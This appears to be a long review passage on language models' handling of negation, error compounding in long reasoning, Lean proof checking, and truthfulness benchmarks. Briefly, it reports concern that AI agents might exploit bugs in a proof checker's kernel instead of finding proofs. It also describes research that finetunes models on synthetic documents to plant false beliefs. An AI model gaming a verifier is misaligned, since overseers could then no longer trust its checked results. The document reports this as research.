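Models did pass one of Asher and Bhar's tests of negation. The researchers took BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, and compared its internal summaries of contexts such as "There was a red car" and "There was no red car". The summaries were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.986 (1 means they point in the same direction). After further training on question answering, the similarity fell to between 0.34 and 0.38 in the larger version of BERT. The large models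 they tested then answered every question about the cars correctly. Asher and Bhar suggest that these models had learned to treat "yes" and "no" as the only two options, which comes close to the logical meaning of negation.

### Negation as an operation on probabilities

Asher and Bhar's repair is to stop treating "not" as one more token. The model assigns probabilities only to positive statements, and a rule computes the rest. In a context $C$,

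$$\mu(\neg\varphi \mid C) = 1 - \mu(\varphi \mid C)$$

For example, a model might complete "The capital of France is" with Paris (0.80), Toulouse (0.15) or Marseille (0.05). The rule then gives "not Paris" 0.20, "not Toulouse" 0.85 and "not Marseille" 0.95. These three values add up to 2, so they cannot be the probabilities of writing each sentence. Asher and Bhar reinterpret each value as the share of possible continuations that are consistent with the sentence, which is much closer to a degree of belief.

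Another rule covers what should follow once a text has denied something. It is the ordinary formula for conditional probability:

$$\mu(A \mid \neg B) = \frac{\mu(A)\,\bigl(1 - \mu(B \mid A)\bigr)}{1 - \mu(B)}$$

If a text states that the capital is not Paris, the probability of Toulouse rises from 0.15 to 0.15/0.20, or 0.75.

In 2024 they tested the repair on pairs of prompts, such as "A teacher is most likely teaching at a" and the same prompt with "not" added. Before any further training, RoBERTa-large, a model similar to BERT, gave the same completion to both prompts in 32 of 51 pairs. With the repair, it did so in none. The repair guarantees this result because it takes the model's five most likely completions of the positive prompt and reverses their order for the negated one.

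A more informative test was to judge whether a hypothesis follows from a context when one or both contain a negation. Asher and Bhar had Llama-2-7B judge the positive sentences and used rules to derive the answers for the negated ones. The table gives percent accuracy on their versions of two standard datasets, RTE and SNLI.

| Test | Llama-2-7B alone | With the repair | Repair applied to correct positive answers |
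|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, prompted | 71 | 80 | 94 |
| SNLI, prompted | 43 | 72 | 96 |
| SNLI, after further training on positive examples | 46 | 73 | 96 |

The last column suggests that most of the remaining errors came from the model's judgments of positive sentences. The rules also depend on how much of a sentence the negation covers. "A man with blue shoes was not sleeping" negates the sleeping but not the shoes. Applying "not" to the whole context lowered accuracy on RTE from 94% to 85%, even when the answers for positive sentences were correct.

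These results come from a small 2023 model giving short answers, and Asher and Bhar did not test the method on long texts. The repair also makes a model coherent without making it accurate. If a model gives "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a probability of 0.7, the rule gives the negation 0.3. These probabilities are consistent, but the false sentence still has the higher one.

### Long chains of reasoning

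Asher and Bhar's other proof concerns chains of deductive steps. Each valid step has a high probability, but below 1, so the chain's probability falls as it grows. They argue that at some point a valid next step will be less probable than an irrelevant sentence, and the model "will eventually surely hallucinate".

The conclusion does not follow, because the probability of the chain so far does not limit the probability of the next step. If every valid step has a probability of 0.99 given the steps before it, a particular chain of 500 steps has a probability of about 0.7%, but the 501st step still has a probability of 0.99. A chain's probability can also fall without any risk of error. If a writer chooses between two equally good wordings at each of 100 steps, any particular text has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, but every such text is valid.

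A better argument counts errors instead of probabilities of strings. It is associated with Yann LeCun, a computer scientist known for early work on neural networks. Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is still correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n$$

One can apply the same formula to steps of reasoning:

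| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

In posts reproduced on the Japanese-language page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun says that training can make $e$ smaller but cannot eliminate the problem. His slides for a New York University seminar, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, state that the formula assumes independent errors. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, says it also assumes that the error rate is the same at every position and that no error is ever repaired. The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether real systems meet these conditions.

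### Uneven and connected errors

Error rates are not the same at every position. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context. They propose to count these $k$ key tokens separately:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens, each with an independent 1% chance of error, and errors elsewhere are negligible. The text has a 40% chance of being correct, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens had that error rate. The key tokens include factual claims and logical operators, so the text's reliability depends partly on whether the model uses "not" correctly.

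But if key tokens always make up 9% of the text, their number grows in proportion to the text's length, and the chance of success still decays exponentially, though more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, and their argument depends on this. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the three quantities in their formula together.

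Errors aren't independent, which can help or hurt. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 100 steps each and gets 1% of the steps wrong, making about 100 errors in all. About 37 answers would be free of errors if the errors were independent, but 90 would be if the errors fell ten at a time in ten of the answers.

Errors cluster in this way partly because they cause further errors. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), two models often got the last digit of an answer wrong after generating the earlier digits themselves, but did better when given the correct earlier digits. The paper suggests that after making a mistake, a model may continue as if the text were the kind that contains mistakes. This would fit Ravfogel and colleagues' finding that a false statement lowers a network's confidence in the true completion of the next one.

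*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) expresses this effect in a simple model. If each earlier error raises the later failure rate by a fixed amount $c$, and the failure rate of a clean chain is $\bar q$, the failure rate at step $t$ is roughly

$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1 + c)^{t-1}$$

With $\bar q$ at 0.1% and $c$ at 0.05, the failure rate reaches 12.5% by step 100, which is higher than LeCun's formula assumes. The paper presents the model as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

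Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured a related kind of accumulation in base models with up to about 70 billion parameters. If a model matched human text, its uncertainty about the next token at each step of its own text would roughly equal its loss on human text. Instead, uncertainty rose steadily as the models generated text, up to the 1,024-token limit. Larger models did little better on Wikipedia passages and stories, and moderately better on code.

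Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to rare items. In their simplified theory, a model starts to drift after it generates something it saw only once in training. Ordinary prose keeps introducing new rare items however large the corpus is, while code introduces fewer. By their estimate, a tenfold improvement on prose could take ten billion times as much data. The rising uncertainty is evidence that next-token training alone leaves models prone to drift, though uncertainty isn't the same as falsehood.

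### Correcting errors

The assumption that errors are permanent matters most for long chains. Suppose a chain that is on track goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and one that has gone wrong returns to the right track with probability $r$. In the long run it is on track with probability

$$\frac{r}{e + r}$$

With an error rate of 1% and a 10% chance of recovery, the chance that the reasoning is correct is 91% at both step 100 and step 10,000. Miranda proposes testing a model of this kind against the exponential formula. The model gives the chance that the reasoning ends up correct, not that it contains no mistakes, so it suits a scratchpad better than a finished paper.

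A reply in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* is that models already correct their own errors. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, it can revise a wrong estimate, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. A defender of LeCun answered that long generated texts become less and less like the training text, and that models have few examples of how to recover when this happens. On this view, models should have the most trouble with kinds of writing where people do their thinking in private. The defender expected scientific papers to be much harder for models than forum posts, because a published paper shows the final argument but few of the mistakes its writers corrected.

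Recovery also requires detecting the error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) cites growing evidence that models' ability to correct themselves without outside feedback is fundamentally limited. It proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which resist correction more than the shallow errors of weaker models. If so, $r$ may be small for the very errors that remain in a strong model, unless something outside the model can detect them.

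### Proofs that a program checks

Mathematics has such a detector in Lean, a programming language in which people or models can write proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

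On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He produced it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal error, a proof of this length would be correct about once in 24 million attempts.

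The proof shows that the conclusion of LeCun's formula does not have to hold for systems built around a language model. It does not refute the formula for a model that writes without feedback, because the proof took what Torres describes as months of repeated, expert-guided work.

A checker can greatly reduce the chance that a model fails on a long task. Suppose a model gets a step wrong 30% of the time but can try it up to 20 times, and the checker rejects every wrong attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Over 17 million steps, the chance that the model gets stuck on at least one is about 0.06%.

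The checker has to be extremely reliable for this to work. If it accepts 1% of wrong steps, as a person or another language model might, and the model retries until a step is accepted, then about 0.4% of accepted steps are wrong. At that rate, 65% of 100-step chains are free of errors, but only about 1.4% of 1,000-step chains are.

These successful proofs are therefore weak evidence about next-token training. The training helps a model propose steps that are often right, but the checker rejects the invalid ones, and the models have also been through post-training.

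A wrong sign is about the smallest change that can make a true mathematical statement false, and it can go unnoticed without a check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts and withdrew three of them within 24 hours because of errors, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, that the cause was a sign error and that none of the three came with Lean code.

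### What the checker leaves open

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it does. Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean lets the variables be any natural number. Lean's natural numbers include zero, which makes the statement false, since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

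An error of this kind can also make a statement easier to prove than the intended one. Buzzard therefore recommends checking that the formal statement has the same meaning as the informal one, that the code compiles, that the theorem it proves is exactly that formal statement, and that the proof does not depend on a bug in the kernel. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, he counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

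The Riemann proof passed all four tests. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that experts had already vetted the formal statement as part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the library's version of the hypothesis. Several separately written checkers also accepted the proof, and two of those checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

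These precautions had become more important during the year. Breitner, who wrote one of the verified checkers, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become good at finding bugs in the kernel, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner had not seen an agent attempt this without being asked to.

Even when a proof passes a check, the prose that accompanies it may also be wrong. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so the written argument could contain an invalid step that Lean never checked.

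Most scientific claims have no formal version that a program can check. For example, we can't derive from axioms whether a drug lowers mortality. If a model changes "not" to "now" while editing a results section, the sentence is still grammatical, and there is no proof checker to catch the error.

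## Experiments on negation and consistency

About a quarter of English sentences contain a negation, so language models are trained on many of them. Yet in experiments since 2020, models have made many more mistakes on negated text than on the same text without the negation.

### Early failures

BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, completes "A beagle is a type of" with "dog". Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze showed in 2020 that it gives the same completion for "A beagle is not a type of" (recounted in Rezaei and Blanco, 2025, *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*). Allyson Ettinger reported the same kind of failure that year with "A robin is not a", which BERT completed with "bird".

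In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested how well GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which generate text one token at a time, handle negation. Among these models, larger ones did no better than smaller ones and sometimes did worse. Only instruction tuning improved the results.

A model can also score fairly well on questions about negated text without handling the negation properly. CondaQA, a set of 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages, tests for this by adding edited versions of each passage. One edit removes the negation, and another changes what it applies to. The best model in the original study had 3 billion parameters and answered 73% of the questions correctly, but it was right about every version of a passage only 42% of the time, compared with 81% for people.

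Rezaei and Blanco suspected that BERT's training had included no cases in which adding or removing a negation makes a text incoherent. They trained it further on pairs of Wikipedia sentences, half of which had a negation added to or removed from the second sentence. The model had to judge whether the second sentence really followed the first. This raised the larger BERT's consistency on CondaQA from 3.6% to 11.1%, which is still very low. They had also tried to get Llama-2 and GPT-4 to make the edits, but both kept changing other words in ways that preserved the meaning. They suggest that developers had trained these models to be truthful, which made them less likely to write sentences that contradict the facts.

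### A shift in the right direction

A wrong answer does not show whether a model ignored the "not" or gave it too little weight. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguished between the two in six open base models with about 7 billion parameters each. They worded each of 162 questions four ways, giving 648 prompts. Each prompt has an affirmative and a negated version, with one correct answer for each. For example, the answer to "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" is "frog", and the answer to "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" is "dog".

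A model is accurate on a prompt if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one. It is *sensitive* to the negation if "not" makes "dog" more likely relative to "frog", even if "frog" remains more likely. For example, if "frog" is 50 times as likely as "dog" without "not" and twice as likely with it, the model is sensitive but still wrong. The table gives percentages, and its last column shows accuracy on negated prompts after Zhou and colleagues disabled some of the network's later components.

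| Model | Accuracy without negation | Accuracy with negation | Sensitivity | Accuracy with negation, components disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

A model that ignored "not" would prefer the same answer in both versions, so it would be right on only about 4 to 8% of the negated prompts. These models were right on about half of them, and "not" shifted the probabilities in the right direction in over 95% of pairs. The negation therefore affects their predictions, but often too little to change the preferred answer.

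Accuracy depends on which answers are compared. "Frog" is one of the first amphibians that come to mind, while "dog" is only one of hundreds of animals that would be correct. When Zhou and colleagues compared averages over several answers of each kind in some later experiments, accuracy on negated prompts rose greatly. The low figures partly reflect the choice of words, but the models also wrote plain falsehoods such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

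### How a network computes "not"

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and other components then transform the information at each position.

Zhou and colleagues considered two ways in which such a network could handle "X that is not Y". It could construct a representation of "not Y" as a concept of its own, so that "not gas" becomes something close to "solid". Or it could bring up everything related to X and then suppress whatever has the property Y. They examined Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and found that both networks do both:

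1. In the early layers, attention heads copy "not" to the position of the word it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from that position whether the prompt contained a negation.
2. In the middle layers, around layer 14 in Llama, other heads carry the combined information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Zhou and colleagues translated the output of these heads into words. It favoured "solid" after "not gas", "America" after "not in Asia" and "inland" after "not located near the ocean". They found words of this kind for more than 80% of prompts.
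3. The same heads lower the scores of words related to Y, such as "Europeans" when Y is "Europe". Zhou and colleagues found this for just over 30% of prompts, so they consider construction the more important mechanism.
4. Later components turn the constructed concept into specific answers, such as "Windows" for an operating system that is not open source.

Disabling the attention heads around layer 14 sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts, so the middle layers causally affect that accuracy. But disabling the heads around layer 17 raised accuracy. These later heads, which Zhou and colleagues call shortcut heads, promote words that often occur with Y, such as "frog" with "amphibian", whether or not the prompt contains "not".

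Zhou and colleagues disabled a head by letting it take information only from the first token and the current one. Doing this to every head from some middle or late layer onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%, while accuracy without negation stayed close to normal. These gains are best cases, since they tried every starting layer on the same prompts and reported the best. About a third of the answers to negated prompts were still wrong, so the shortcut heads explain only part of the failure.

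Because these are base models, the shortcuts must come from next-token training. Zhou and colleagues followed OLMo-2's progress using released copies of the model saved during pretraining. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply, then rose and levelled off, although the model was sensitive to negation from an early stage. The network may have first learned which words go together and only later learned how much "not" should change its predictions. Learning either one lowers the loss, and in most text that mentions amphibians, "frog" is a likely word with or without a "not" nearby.

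### Repeating the original answer

Post-training does not remove the problem. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues tested eight post-trained models, two of them commercial. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing benchmarks, which gave 105,048 pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be a good answer to the second question. The table shows how often models that answered the original question correctly repeated that answer for the negated one.

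| Model | Original answer repeated under negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 37.4% |

When the models did change their answer, the new answer was of the right kind (for example, another city in place of a city) 87 to 98% of the time. In the Gemma family, larger models repeated their original answer less often, unlike the models that Truong and colleagues tested in 2023.

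These rates may overstate the problem, because people rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" A model that treats the "not" as a mistake and answers the question without it would count as failing. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but not that they were natural. The objection is weaker for one of the benchmarks, where models complete sentences such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". Chiesa was a footballer, so a model that repeats its original answer has written a false sentence. On this benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer 49% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 56%.

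In the open models, Yoon and colleagues found that repetition was more common when the model was more confident of the original answer. This is surprising, since someone who is certain that Madrid is the capital should find it easier to avoid saying so. According to classical accounts of how people understand negation, they first represent the statement without the "not" and then use it to work out what to exclude. Yoon and colleagues looked inside four of the models, mainly Gemma 3-12B, and found a different process:

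- Adding "not" shifts the activations at the end of the prompt in nearly the same direction for every question. The shift signals that there is a negation but does not specify an alternative answer.
- After this signal, attention heads that retrieve the original answer become less active, and heads that retrieve the kind of answer (a city, say) become more active.
- Other components raise the scores of a few favourite alternatives, such as "Paris". The favourites stay much the same whichever answer the model needs to avoid.

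This process can fail because the model supports the original answer too strongly for the reduction to offset, or because the original answer is itself one of the favourites, as "Paris" would be for a question about France. In one important head, the share of attention on the words that identify the answer fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Removing the contribution of such heads and doubling the change in the other components corrected about 42% of the failures.

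The first kind of failure may also help explain why larger models once did worse. If a larger model learns facts more firmly but gives "not" no more weight, it will repeat those facts more reliably even when the prompt negates them.

Yoon and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a training method that exaggerates the change a model already makes. Let $z$ be the model's scores for possible next tokens after the original question (the numbers it converts into probabilities), and $z_{\text{not}}$ its scores after the negated one. The training target is

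$$z + \beta\,(z_{\text{not}} - z), \qquad \beta \ge 1$$

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" scores 4 after the original question. Adding "not" changes the scores to 7 and 5, so "Madrid" still scores higher. With $\beta = 2$, the changes double and the scores become 4 and 6, so "Paris" scores higher. The method uses the smallest $\beta$ that puts some alternative ahead of the original answer by a required margin, which is larger when the model was more confident of the original answer.

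They trained Gemma 3-12B this way on one of the six benchmarks. On the other five, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 47% to 85%, while the model's average score on general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. The model could learn to use "not" much more effectively without losing other abilities. But the method requires pairs of questions with and without a negation, and a penalty for failing to distinguish them, and ordinary next-token training includes neither.

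### Questions with two readings

Other tests ask models yes-or-no questions, whose wording can affect the answers as much as their logic. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on simple inferences with words like "probably" and "must". One prompt states that Savir must be at the party and asks whether it is true that Savir will probably be there. Other versions replace "true" with "false", "incorrect" or "not correct", which reverses the right answer. Where possible, the models answered without reasoning first.

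Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell from 71% with "Is it true that" to 58% with "Is it false that". Accuracy was much lower with "not correct" or "not valid" than with "incorrect" or "invalid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time with "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 17.5% with the "not" versions. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 20.8%.

Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so an accuracy of 17.5% needs another explanation. Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that Savir will be there?" can be a request for agreement, like "Isn't it correct?", in which case "yes" means that Savir will be there. Scoring Sonnet's answers this way raises its accuracy to 82.5%, about the same as with "incorrect". The large drop therefore probably comes from a difference in interpretation rather than a failure of logic. The smaller drop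 with "Is it false that", which can't be read as a request for agreement, is better evidence of trouble with negation.

Many of the smaller models gave the same answer to most questions. To expose this, Hasan and colleagues scored each model by its accuracy on questions whose right answer was "yes" or its accuracy on those whose right answer was "no", whichever was lower. A model that always answers "yes" scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 50%. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%, and the highest score was 67.5%. The results were similar for questions without negation, so negated wording alone does not explain the bias.

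Bias and negation are also hard to separate in moral questions. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (January 2026) audited 39,975 decisions by 23 models on 14 ethical scenarios and found that some models endorsed an action 80 to 97% of the time even when asked whether the person should not do it. A model could answer this way because it missed the "not" or because it tends to agree with questions. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) therefore distinguishes models whose position changes too little when a question becomes negative from models that change position too much because they go along with the wording.

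### A claim and its negation

Asher and Bhar's proofs about the probabilities of strings did not settle how often a model's judgments of a claim and its negation conflict. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in 12 open base models in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*. They compared the probability of "dog" after "A Golden Retriever is a" with its probability after "A Golden Retriever is not a". Only one of the completed sentences is true, so the model should treat "dog" as a plausible continuation in exactly one of them.

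Even a suitable word can have a low probability if many others would also fit. Richardson and colleagues therefore multiply the odds of the word by an estimate of how many plausible continuations there are. Let $p$ and $q$ be the resulting probabilities that "dog" is plausible in the positive and the negated sentence. If the two are independent, the probability that it is plausible in exactly one of them is

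$$p\,(1-q) + q\,(1-p)$$

The model passes if this value exceeds one half, which happens only when one of $p$ and $q$ is above one half and the other is below. Random guessing would pass half the time. The models passed on only 16 to 23% of examples, with no clear improvement from the smallest to the largest. In most cases they treated the word as plausible in both sentences or in neither.

These low scores do not show that the models believe contradictions. The test measures only the probability of the next word, and a sentence can continue after that word. "A Golden Retriever is not a dog for people who are never at home" is sensible, so a good model of text should give "dog" some probability after "not a". "Dog" might also have a low probability in both sentences because writers tend to use a different word there.

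Another test illustrates the same difficulty. If a Golden Retriever is a dog, it is a mammal, so a model that accepts "dog" should accept "mammal" too. Gemma's pass rate on this test fell from 80% with 270 million parameters to 45% with 12 billion, because the larger models more often gave the narrower word the higher probability. People describing a Golden Retriever presumably write "dog" far more often than "mammal", so a model can become better at predicting text and look less logical by this measure. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

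The experiments used only open base models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, so the figures do not cover the large commercial models. Asking models directly about each claim and its negation would be a fairer test, but the experiments did not include this.

### Training on documents labelled false

The experiments so far concern negations in a prompt. Negations in training text raise a different problem, because a document that denies a claim usually has to state it. A model trained on many such documents might learn the claim but not the denial.

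In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been through post-training, on 40,000 such documents about one claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They used the same kind of loss as in pretraining. The model often adopted the claim. For example, after training on documents in which bakers bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, it used the false temperature in related tasks.

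In a further experiment, Slocum and colleagues began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were false. The warnings weakened the models' belief in blatant falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on more plausible ones, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Making the warnings more conspicuous did not help. Yet when asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the warning and recognised that the contents were false.

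The loss helps explain this. Each document is one warning followed by a long text that treats the claim as true. A model could predict that text by learning to use the claim only after a warning, or by learning to use it everywhere. Both have the same loss on these documents, because every document has a warning. Their loss on the web pages could differ only if those pages happened to discuss the same subject, so which one the model learns depends on how the network generalises.

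The model did not adopt the claims when Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with conversations. Each conversation began with an instruction that the following facts were false but that the model must pretend they were true. Without that instruction, the trained model did not assert even the plausible claims. They suggest that the model learned the claims as part of a role and kept them separate from its normal answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents was less effective.

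In informal experiments posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, gabeorosan also found that models mostly ignored a plain statement that the document was false. Attributing the document to a known fiction writer, or adding a credible expert's statement that it was false, reduced belief significantly more. The post's suggested explanation is that these framings resemble ordinary training text. This would fit the experiments on source labels, in which models learned to trust or distrust a source from how well other text agreed with it. Training text contains plenty of fiction and expert corrections, but few documents in which a statement that the text is false is followed by a long argument that it is true.

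## Observation: how truthful released models are, before and after post-training

Almost all language models in public use have had post-training, so their answers are only indirect evidence about next-token prediction. A 2021 test of truthfulness is still useful because most of the models tested were base models.

### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested an initial set on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used this experience to write 380 more without testing them on the model. They aimed to elicit imitative falsehoods, which a model produces because they are common in its training distribution. For example, GPT-3 answered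 that coughing can help stop a heart attack.

An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. A person with internet access gave truthful answers to 94% of a sample of the questions. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the largest GPT-3 was truthful on 20%, and the smaller versions were truthful more often. The table gives percentages, and its last column can be calculated from the two before it.

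| GPT-3 parameters | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative | Truthful share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 | 19.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 | 22.4 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 | 20.2 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 | 18.6 |

Much of the decline in truthfulness came from larger versions giving fewer uninformative answers. When asked what would happen if a penny dropped from the top of the Empire State Building hit you, the 6.7-billion-parameter version answered "I have no comment", which counts as truthful, and the largest answered falsely that you would be killed. Among informative answers, the truthful share stayed at about a fifth as model size increased 500-fold.

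Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, so empty answers don't explain the whole trend. On that version, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 12% less truthful than the smallest, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

Lin and colleagues also turned the questions into ordinary trivia of the same form by changing one to three words in each. Larger models were more truthful on these questions in every model family. Greater size therefore helped where most writers get the answer right, but not where a misconception is popular. The voting argument predicts this pattern for greedy decoding, which these models used.

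A prompt that encouraged true answers made the largest GPT-3 much more truthful without further training. The share of questions that received a false, informative answer fell from 79% to 42%, while the share that received a true, informative answer rose slightly, from 18% to 21%. If the prompt had only made the model withhold answers at random, the share with true, informative answers would have fallen to about 12%. This suggests that the base model had some information about which of its answers were false, but made little use of it with the ordinary prompt.

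The downward trend did not last. On the multiple-choice version, three newer model families improved with size among their largest models, though slowly:

- OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, on human preferences.
- Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. Without this step, its larger models did worse, as GPT-3's had.
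- DeepMind had filtered the pretraining text of its model Gopher more heavily for high-quality, scientific sources.

Gopher's results suggest that changing the training text can reverse the trend without changing the objective, although Gopher also differed from GPT-3 in other ways. Lin and colleagues extrapolated InstructGPT's improvement in a straight line and estimated that a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%, compared with 95% for people. They expected faster progress in practice, mainly from methods other than increasing model size.

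A high score on TruthfulQA is now hard to interpret. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them. The bias toward "no" that complicated Joshi and colleagues' results can also raise a score. The test covers only short answers to general questions, and Lin and colleagues warned that doing well on it doesn't imply truthfulness in a specialised field.

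### Why a model that does not know still answers

Models also give false answers to questions that have no popular misconception, because they guess. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues asked two post-trained OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, each question once without mentioning scoring, and once while telling the model that only correct answers earn credit, so it should make its best guess. The table gives percentages.

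| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

Without the instruction, o4-mini was more accurate than the newer GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Its higher accuracy came from guessing, and GPT-5-mini was the more accurate model once the instruction was added.

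These figures also show that GPT-5-mini had been good at choosing which questions to skip. It was right on 43% of the questions it first chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered another 62% or so of the full set, but its accuracy on the full set rose by less than 6 points, so only about 9% of the extra guesses were right.

A little algebra shows why the usual scoring rewards guessing. Suppose a right answer scores 1, no answer scores 0, and a wrong answer costs a penalty $L$. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right gains by answering only if

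$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, so $L$ is zero and a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. For example, guessing a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while admitting ignorance scores zero. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. This threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and to 90% with a penalty of 9.

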